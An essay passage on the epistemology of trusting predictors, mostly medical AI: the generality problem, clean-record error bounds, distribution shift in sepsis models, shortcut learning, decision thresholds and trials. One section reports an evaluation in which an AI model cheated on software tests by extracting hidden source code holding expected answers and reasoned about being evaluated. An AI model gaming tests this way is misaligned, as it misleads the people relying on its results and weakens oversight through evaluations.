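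Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type. A philosopher who picks whichever type gives the verdict she already wanted is like a racing expert who explains every win by saying that the horse was of "the suitable type". The rule must also give sensible verdicts without relying on a hidden notion of good evidence, for instance by sorting beliefs by whether their evidence is adequate. Conee and Feldman call the prospects of finding such a rule "worse than bleak".

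A medical test shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose 10,000 people are tested for a disease that 500 of them have. The test gives a positive result for 90% of the people who have the disease and a negative result for 95% of those who don't.

| Result | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 475 | 925 | 48.6% |
| Negative | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 | 99.4% |
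| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 94.75% |

A doctor who tells a patient that he is ill because he tested positive is relying on a test that is right 94.75% of the time overall, but whose positive results are wrong slightly more often than they are right.

I think the second figure is the better guide. Her belief that someone is ill never comes from a negative result, so the 9,025 correct negative results don't support it. The overall figure is also unimpressive, because someone who skipped the test and declared everybody healthy would be right 95% of the time.

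The same reasoning supports dividing the class further, though. Suppose 1,000 of the people have symptoms, 300 of those are ill, and the test works equally well with or without symptoms. Among people with symptoms, 270 of 305 positive results are right, or 88.5%. Among the rest, only 180 of 620 are right, or 29%. So a doctor can be fairly confident in a positive result if her patient has symptoms, but should doubt it if the patient feels well. She could keep dividing by age, sex and family history until the class contained only this patient. The test would then be right either always or never, so no false belief could count as reliably formed.

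### Where to stop dividing

Some reliabilists ask how ordinary people would describe the process. Beddor reports an experiment in which the philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable each process was and another rated how justified the belief was, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly.

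People seem to share a rough way of sorting processes. It may be too rough for the medical test, because most people would probably say that the doctor "read the result" whether it was positive or negative. Conee and Feldman make the same complaint about glancing, which is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He takes the process to be the full procedure that the believer's mind carries out, together with factors such as lighting and attention that affect how well it works. This works for Smith and her tree. But two doctors can read a result in the same way, one in a screening clinic and the other in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill. Positive results are right far more often in the specialist clinic, and nothing in the doctors' thinking explains the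 difference. Lyons therefore also has to explain which surroundings count.

Very narrow types bring a different problem. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones believes, for no good reason, that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, the narrow process that leads from that leaf to that belief is always right, although his reasoning is nonsense. Kelly Becker tries to avoid such results by using the narrowest process that is causally at work and is not tied to a particular belief. For the medical test, the second condition may rule out "believing a positive result", which only produces the belief that someone is ill. The figure for the doctor would then be 94.75% again.

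James Beebe's proposal fits the test best. He starts with a broad class of beliefs and keeps dividing it as long as the divisions change how often the beliefs are true. This separates positive from negative results, and then patients with symptoms from patients without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the method either fails to pick out a single type or makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable, as happens when the class contains only one patient.

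Michael Bishop argues that every theory of justification faces the generality problem, because people sometimes believe something because they think they reached it by a reliable method. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the problem is specific to process reliabilism. Bishop seems right at least about the doctor. She believes the result because she thinks the test is reliable, so an internalist who asks for her reasons also has to decide whether she may cite 94.75% or must cite 48.6%.

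Evidentialists answer more simply that all the doctor's evidence counts, including the positive result and the patient's symptoms. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave similar advice about probability, recommending the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His rule would not satisfy Conee and Feldman, since it depends on what evidence people have. But the doctor can use it to choose a figure, and to know that she should stop narrowing the class when she runs out of past cases.

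### How much a clean record proves

The number of cases matters even when a record contains no errors. Suppose a program has been right in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

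The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Ten error-free trials support only the claim that it is under 26% (the approximation is crude for small numbers and gives 30%). A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

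"95% confidence" means that a program with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. The chance that this program's error rate is below 1% may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the trials.

The limit has to be calculated separately for each group of patients. If only ten of the 300 had a pacemaker, the record supports "under 1%" for patients like the whole group but only "under 26%" for patients with pacemakers. Following Reichenbach's advice to use a narrow class therefore involves a tradeoff, because a narrower class fits the patient better but contains fewer cases, which makes the limit less precise.

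The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the record because it had no errors. Suppose 20 companies each test a program on 300 patients, and every program has a true error rate of 1%. The chance that at least one program makes no errors is about 63%. If only that program's company publishes its result, readers will think its program is better than the others.

The trials must be independent as well. Three hundred ECGs from 30 patients are not independent trials, because whatever makes the program misread one of a patient's ECGs will probably make it misread the others. Some hospital programs calculate a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and 90 correct scores in a row for one healthy patient are closer to one success than to 90.

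### When the next patients are different

Even a very long track record supports predictions about new cases only if those cases resemble the old ones. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots at her local gym. Her friend Henry can tell from watching her that her technique is reliable, though he could not describe it in detail. He is much like a doctor who has read a clinical trial. But Henry has watched her only in that gym, so he has little idea how well she would shoot outdoors in a wind.

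The success rate can change because the mix of cases changes. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the cases, and the program is wrong about a share $e_k$ of that group, its overall error rate is

$$\sum_k w_k e_k.$$

Suppose a program is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Its overall error rate is 7.5% in a hospital where 90% of the patients are young and 27.5% in one where 90% are old, although it does equally well with each group in both hospitals. A positive result from a classifier is also less likely to be right where what it detects is rarer, so even an accurate face classifier would mostly flag innocent people in an ordinary town.

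The error rates $e_k$ can also change if a clue that used to go with a disease no longer does. Statisticians call either kind of change a distribution shift.

A predictor's track record can depend heavily on where it was compiled, as a widely used program for predicting sepsis shows. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs, which measure how well a program ranks cases, between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan checked the program's scores against about 38,000 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical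 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Those results concern the first version of the model. Epic released a second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The table gives the second version's results when each site set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

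| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert level (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The program ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was about three times as common. Nobody could have worked out either fact from a single figure for the whole program.

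All four sites had adjusted the new version using records of their own earlier patients, so the study does not show how well it would do at a hospital that skipped this step. On the developer's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the program on its own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

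The philosopher Matthew Frise has raised a related problem for reliabilism, which is that processes become more or less reliable over time. Believing the weather forecast is a more reliable process than it was 20 years ago, and reliabilists have not settled which years count. For a program with numbered versions, it is fairly clear in practice which record to use. The first version's failures are weak evidence about the second, because the second is a different type of model. A hospital still using the first version has no reason to trust it more because the second has succeeded.

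### Shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Often the X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and the rest from another, so the networks could use any difference between the collections as a clue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied methods for explaining networks to such systems and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They also found that systems that appeared accurate failed in new hospitals.

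In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of programs that used X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, and judged that none of the programs was fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts, such as using the patient's position or text printed on the image, as a major reason for the lack of usable programs, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. Extra X-rays from the same two collections would contain the same difference, so a longer track record on them would not show whether the program works when that difference is absent.

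DeGrave and colleagues argue that a test in another hospital is not enough to expose a shortcut. Suppose a program has learned to recognise X-rays of patients who are lying down. If the second hospital also X-rays its sickest patients in bed, the program will do well there too. It will fail only on X-rays of healthy patients lying down or sick patients standing up. Jones's method for identifying elms has the same weakness, since his results will be right until he meets another kind of tree with 54 notches on its leaves.

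Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that detect superficial differences between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The researchers found both differences in one public collection, COVIDx, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is good evidence that careful curation helps. But each network detects only the kind of difference it was built to find, so a clean result does not rule out shortcuts nobody has thought of.

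### How the scoring changes the record

The same program can have different track records on the same cases, depending on how its predictions are counted. The sepsis program produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in Michigan the typical patient received 93. Wong and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once and found that 13–26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point after an alert. They then scored every prediction separately and found that sepsis followed within four hours of only 2–4% of alerts. The first figure is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a flagged patient will become ill during her stay, and the second to a nurse deciding whether to hurry to the bedside now.

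The definition of success can matter even more, as a test of OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6 Sol shows (METR, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

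| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something nobody asked it to do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that choice is not neutral either. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

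The standard method seems the most sensible for someone who wants to give the model real work, because an employer doesn't want software that only appears to pass its tests. But even a perfect score on the longest tasks would prove little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. By the formula for clean records, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

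METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, so its test record is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

### Checking a gauge against itself

So far the records have come from comparing outputs with something else. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who builds a record without such a comparison. Her fuel gauge is accurate, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. In the day-by-day version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day. Roxanne believes that the tank is full, notes that this matches the reading, and infers that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has a flawless record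 and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Nearly everyone agrees that such bootstrapping cannot justify her conclusion, but simple reliabilism seems to imply that it does, because each step uses a reliable process. She reads the dial reliably and believes an accurate gauge. She then combines the two beliefs by deduction and generalises from ten successes by induction. Vogel directed the example at reliabilism about knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that it is easily adapted to justification.

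Barnett argues that the reasoning is hard to block after the first step. If Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is right today. And if she is justified in believing that it has been right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable. He concludes that her mistake was to believe the gauge on the first day. On his view, nobody is justified in trusting such a source unless they already have justification to think it reliable.

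This is close to what BonJour demanded of Norman. Reliabilists can reach the same verdict by describing Roxanne's process broadly, as they can with Bertrand and his app. But they would need a principled reason to prefer that description to "believing this gauge", so they face the generality problem again.

Other philosophers accept the first belief but object to the procedure. One suggestion is that Roxanne's investigation is no-lose because it could never have counted against the gauge. An advantage of this view is that people don't have to establish that every source is reliable before they use it. James Van Cleve has argued that such a requirement leads to widespread scepticism, since nobody could meet it for her senses without using them. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was also mostly optimistic that people can be justified in calling a source of belief reliable despite some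 circularity.

Roxanne's record is flawed however that dispute is settled. Her notebook would show ten matches whether or not the gauge worked, so the matches are not evidence either way. Suppose she had measured the fuel with a dipstick instead. A broken gauge that pointed at random to one of five levels would agree with the dipstick ten times running only about once in ten million attempts ($5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$), so ten matches would be excellent evidence that the gauge worked. People can check most predictors against some independent measure like the dipstick, even if they cannot check their own senses as a whole this way.

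It can be hard to keep that check separate from the predictor. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if her organs were failing and doctors had both tested her for infection and given her at least two doses of antibiotics. The new program's alerts were live, so an alert could have prompted the test and the antibiotics, which would have helped it count as correct. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the sites introduced the program, which suggests that this did not happen often. The definition could also have made the program look less accurate than it was, because an alert for an infection that doctors never suspected or treated would have counted as a false alarm.

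The first version had a more direct problem because it used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor orders antibiotics when she suspects an infection, so a high score partly reflected her own suspicion. If she took the score as confirmation, she would be counting her own opinion twice.

A match between predictions and correct answers is no evidence of reliability if one was copied from the other, because they were bound to match. Roxanne recorded the gauge's reading as the true fuel level. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code, it could copy in the other direction, submitting that answer as its own work.

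## From an accurate forecast to a sound recommendation

Suppose a hospital has checked a predictor against an independent measure, on enough of its own patients to know how often the predictor is right. The hospital still has to decide what to recommend. That decision depends on how likely an outcome is, which the predictor forecasts, but also on how bad each mistake would be, what the patient wants and what acting would change, none of which the accuracy rate measures.

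### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys thinks such a count is not enough to justify even belief. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a few very bad errors can undermine the claim that a predictor provides knowledge, even if they are too rare to affect its success rate. Durán illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects from images of their faces. It is nearly always right, but one day it picks out an innocent person. On Humphreys's view, that single error can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable.

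Some arithmetic shows why error rates alone cannot guide action. Suppose system A is wrong in 2% of cases, and each error costs one unit. System B is wrong in only 1% of cases, but one in 20 of its errors costs 100 units and the rest cost one. The expected losses per case are

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.01 \times (0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100) = 0.0595.$$

B is right more often, but its errors do its users almost three times as much harm in total. It is the worse choice whenever a serious error does more harm than 21 ordinary ones. A trial might not reveal this, because B makes a serious error in only one case in 2,000. A trial with 300 patients has an 86% chance of including no serious errors, and B would then look both more accurate and harmless.

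The example supports Humphreys more on action than on belief. Someone who only wants a true answer about the next case should still prefer B. Severity may also matter to belief, depending on what makes an error serious. Picking out the wrong suspect is serious because of what the police may do to him, though the program may only have confused two men who look alike. Other errors are serious because they are absurd, as when a program finds heart disease in a training dummy. That error suggests the program is responding to something other than hearts, which gives a doctor reason to doubt many of its other outputs. Durán notes that Humphreys offers no test for telling serious errors from ordinary ones.

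Durán's reply begins by separating random errors from systematic ones. He argues that a one-off fault in a calculation is bad luck and no reason to stop trusting an algorithm. Users can check which kind of error occurred by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error returns, it is probably systematic. This test works for intermittent faults, but a trained network with fixed weights would repeat almost all of its errors, so few of them would count as bad luck.

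For systematic errors, Durán's advice depends on what was wrong with the grounds for trusting the program. If conditions have changed, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the program. For example, border guards might stop relying on face recognition while travellers are wearing masks. If the grounds were bad from the start, people should give them up once better ones are available. If nobody had thought of the relevant check, as with the woman whose records included her pets' prescriptions, scientists and the public have to examine the output and may overrule the earlier assessment. Durán admits that these conditions probably don't cover every case. He also thinks it is too much to expect a theory to provide for withdrawing trust after any single serious error.

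That last point is fair because every realistic predictor will eventually make a serious error. But his conditions cover when to keep calling a program reliable, and a hospital choosing between A and B needs to know how much harm the errors would do.

### Whether high stakes change what is justified

The driver who passes his bank on a Friday has the same memory of its Saturday hours whether the stakes are low or high. Most people agree that he should go in and check if a delay would be disastrous, but they disagree about whether the stakes change what he knows or only what it is wise for him to do.

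The second view needs only a simple calculation. Suppose the bank has a 98% chance of being open on Saturday, and the driver would pay £5 to avoid the queue. If finding the bank closed would cost him £10, waiting until Saturday has an expected cost of 20p, so he should drive home. If it would cost him £2,000, the expected cost is £40, so he should join the queue, even though his evidence and the probability are the same in both cases.

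Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that the stakes change what he knows as well.

1. Knowledge does not require certainty, so when little is at stake the driver knows that the bank will be open.
2. Suppose that he also knows this when much is at stake, because his evidence is the same.
3. Then he knows that waiting until Saturday will turn out best.
4. Anyone who knows that an option will turn out best is justified in taking it.
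5. But when so much is at stake, he is not justified in waiting.
6. So when much is at stake, he does not know that the bank will be open.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Fantl and McGrath defend by describing how people deliberate. Someone may weigh the taste of ice cream against its effect on her health, but nobody at the edge of a frozen pond weighs the fact that the ice will hold against the risk that it won't. That seems right about people who reason from plain beliefs. But someone who reasons from probabilities doesn't need to treat "the ice will hold" as a fact, so she can weigh the risk directly.

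Keith DeRose, the philosopher who published the bank example in 1992, argues instead that the standard for applying the word "know" is higher when the stakes are high. The driver can therefore truthfully say "I know" in one case and "I don't know" in the other, although his relation to the facts is the same. The philosopher Baron Reed objects to making knowledge depend on stakes because one person can face two decisions at once. It would be odd to say that a doctor knows her patient is ill for the purposes of a scan but not for an operation.

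Experiments have not settled whether people are less willing to say someone knows something when more depends on it. Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, cites several that support the common assumption that they are. But in 2019 David Rose and colleagues reported finding no such effect in a large study across many countries.

Some philosophers extend the claim from knowledge to justified belief. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), a host who learns that a guest has a peanut allergy may no longer be justified in believing a sandwich is nut-free. Schmidt and Blatt relied on this debate when they asked for more reliable processes where the moral stakes are higher.

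The dispute matters less when a predictor gives probabilities. Fantl and McGrath themselves point out that offering someone an enormous bet on a die does not change her probability that it will land on six. Similarly, a doctor can be equally justified in believing that a patient has a 30% chance of disease whether the doctor is considering a scan or an operation.

The seriousness of a possible mistake matters more in designing a program that gives a verdict, such as "disease" or "no disease", than in designing one that gives a probability. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Whoever sets the probability above which a program prints "disease" makes that decision for everyone who later uses the program.

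### The threshold inside a recommendation

A simple rule shows how values enter into a recommendation. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill, $b$ the benefit of treating her if she is, and $c$ the harm of treating her if she is healthy. Treatment gives her $b$ with probability $p$ and costs her $c$ with probability $1-p$, so it is better than no treatment if

$$pb - (1-p)c > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

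The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this kind of calculation into medicine in 1975. The threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, if the benefit is four times the harm, and 1/2.5, or 0.40, if the benefit is one and a half times the harm.

Suppose a program's forecast for a patient is 0.30. Its designers thought the benefit was four times the harm, so it recommends treatment. The patient dreads the side effects and thinks the benefit is only one and a half times the harm. Counting the harm as one unit, the expected gain is

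$$\text{designers:}\quad 0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5$$

$$\text{patient:}\quad 0.3 \times 1.5 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.25.$$

She should refuse, even though she accepts the forecast completely.

If the program prints only "treat", she cannot discover this disagreement, because it would print the same word for a forecast of 0.21, when she should refuse, and for one of 0.95, when she should accept. Its track record cannot help her, because it shows how often patients with a given forecast were ill, not how much anyone should mind the side effects. Even total trust in the program's forecasts would not commit her to accepting treatment. Total trust lets a predictor choose for her by combining its probabilities with her values, but this program uses its designers' values.

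Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases the tests and referrals the models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Hidden thresholds may help explain the difference, since the models may have treated a missed illness as far worse than an unnecessary test. Or they may have overestimated the chance of illness. The cost alone does not show which explanation is right, or whether the physicians ordered too few tests.

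There is some evidence against a general rule that programs should give forecasts and leave recommendations to doctors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose advice improved on doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions to make with advice from the system. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the advice would have given 31.8%. Those who received a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time.

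So a plain recommendation does not always stop doctors from thinking for themselves. But the experiment counted each choice as optimal or not, which leaves out patients who would disagree about what is best. A program could help these patients by showing its forecast and threshold next to its recommendation.

### Forecasts that depend on past treatment

The threshold rule also assumes that the probability of a bad outcome shows who would benefit from treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the 1990s that shows how this assumption can fail. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

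Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

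Suppose, for illustration, that pneumonia kills 5% of asthmatic patients in intensive care but would kill 25% of them at home. For other patients, the figures are 11% in hospital and 12% at home. A model that learned from hospital records would rank the asthmatic patients as the safest, although admission helps them 20 times as much. The hospital needs to estimate the difference

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{sent home}) - P(\text{death} \mid \text{admitted})$$

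for each kind of patient. The records contain hardly any asthmatic patients who went home, so collecting more records of the same kind would not supply the missing number.

Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same sort of model is good enough for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, whereas doctors want to know what will happen if they change that care.

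The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct what it had learned about asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get unusually prompt care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could see the weight responsible and change it.

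Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 patients from that research. It again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the same explanation applied to these two groups. In this case the readable model was no less accurate than the alternatives. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

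This is one of the best arguments for readable models, but reading the model was not enough. A factor that itself protects patients can look the same in the model as one that gets them better care. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Doctors can make a misleading forecast come true by acting on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre reserves it for the patients whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts and lose the treatment, even though it helped them most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

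The table uses invented figures for 100 patients with each kind of tumour. The model forecasts a six-month survival rate of 60% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones, and the centre sets its threshold at 55%.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 50 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Treat only forecasts above 55% | 60 | 25 | 85 | 0.68 |

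Twenty-five more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up because the two groups now differ more. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the new policy was a success.

A model's AUC may also fall because using the model has helped patients. If doctors give drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, those patients will have fewer heart attacks than the model forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw a useful model. A low AUC at a hospital where doctors already act on a model's forecasts could therefore mean either that the model predicts poorly or that treatment prevented some of the heart attacks it forecast.

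Checking the model's calibration does not solve the problem. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, its use has made no difference to outcomes. For each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. In the example, the forecast of 50% for fast-growing tumours would stay calibrated only if radiotherapy had never helped those patients. But a loss of calibration does not prove harm, since successful treatment also makes forecasts of poor outcomes wrong.

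Their proofs cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the proofs don't establish how often such harm occurs. The example still shows that a model can remain accurate while its use does harm.

A harmful policy can also prevent anyone from finding out that it is harmful. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improved enough to save these patients, the model would still predict low survival, because the hospital would have no recent cases of such patients on the machine.

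EchoNext is less exposed to this danger because it estimates whether a disease is already present, and sending a patient for an ultrasound does not change whether she has it. But acting on the output can still distort the program's record of accuracy. If a hospital scans only the patients the program flags, it will rarely discover the cases the program missed.

### What a trial of the whole decision can show

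Since accuracy does not show whether using a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing its use directly. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers choose at random which doctors or clinics get the model and then compare the two groups' patients. They randomise doctors rather than individual patients because what a doctor learns from the model with one patient can affect how they treat the next. The trial measures the combined effect of the forecast, the doctor's response and the treatment, without anyone having to explain how the model works.

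Data on how medical AI devices affect patient outcomes are rare. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the US regulator had authorised were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

A recent trial in Kenya illustrates this method. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how researchers tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes. The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 clinics. Half the clinicians had the tool, which cost four cents per patient and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. Six Kenyan family doctors then graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the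 tool had made better diagnoses and treatment plans.

The trial did not show that patients did better. It found no statistically significant difference in treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that did not go away. These were rare in both groups, and one of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A common rule of thumb shows why. To detect a difference $d$ between two rates that average $p$, each group needs roughly

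$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients. If treatment failed in 2% of patients and a tool prevented a tenth of those failures, $d$ would be 0.002 and each group would need about 75,000 people.

So the Kenyan result is weak evidence against a benefit to patients. The better grades are encouraging, but the tool pointed out gaps in the notes, and more complete notes may have made the same care look better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better or worse.

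Studies without randomisation often report larger effects. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports cardiac arrests in 2.07% of hospital patients under usual care and 1.06% of those whose doctors used the program. The researchers found a similar advantage when they compared patients with matching characteristics. But matching accounts only for recorded differences between patients, while random assignment also tends to balance unknown ones.

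How a hospital uses a program also matters. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* found mixed results for decision-support programs, with a clear difference between those built into hospital routines and those that only issued alerts. In one American study of pneumonia care, patients had 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days when doctors used such a program. A good result for one way of using a program is therefore limited evidence about another, even if the forecasts are identical.

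When a randomised trial is impractical, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends using existing records to imitate one. Researchers first write down the trial they would have run, including which patients would take part and what doctors would do after an alert. They then look for patients in the records who fit each arm of that trial. The method makes researchers specify the action as well as the forecast, but it cannot correct for differences between the groups that the records leave out.

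Even a large randomised trial measures an average effect on the patients who took part, using outcomes the researchers chose. A trial that counted only deaths could show that following the program's recommendations saves lives, but the patient with a forecast of 0.30 would still have to decide whether her chance of benefiting was worth the side effects.

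## How to check an output whose reasoning is hidden

A track record and a trial both describe groups of patients, but a doctor with one flagged trace wants to know whether this flag is a mistake. When the program is better at the task than she is, she cannot find out by doing the task herself. She can ask for an explanation, read any reasoning the program writes out, or look for a way to test the answer itself.

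### Explanations shown to users

An explanation helps someone check answers only if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right ones and how often she accepts wrong ones. Many experiments instead measured whether people who saw a program's explanations were more accurate than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the program alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one experiment, people sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with help, while the program alone was 87% accurate. People can improve a great deal at such a task just by agreeing with the program more often.

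Suppose a program is right about a share $a$ of yes-or-no questions. An explanation raises the share of its right answers that people accept by $r$, and the share of its wrong answers that they accept by $w$. Their accuracy changes by

$$ar - (1-a)w.$$

Suppose people start accepting 10 percentage points more of a program's right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. If the program is right 87% of the time, they become 7.4 points more accurate without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

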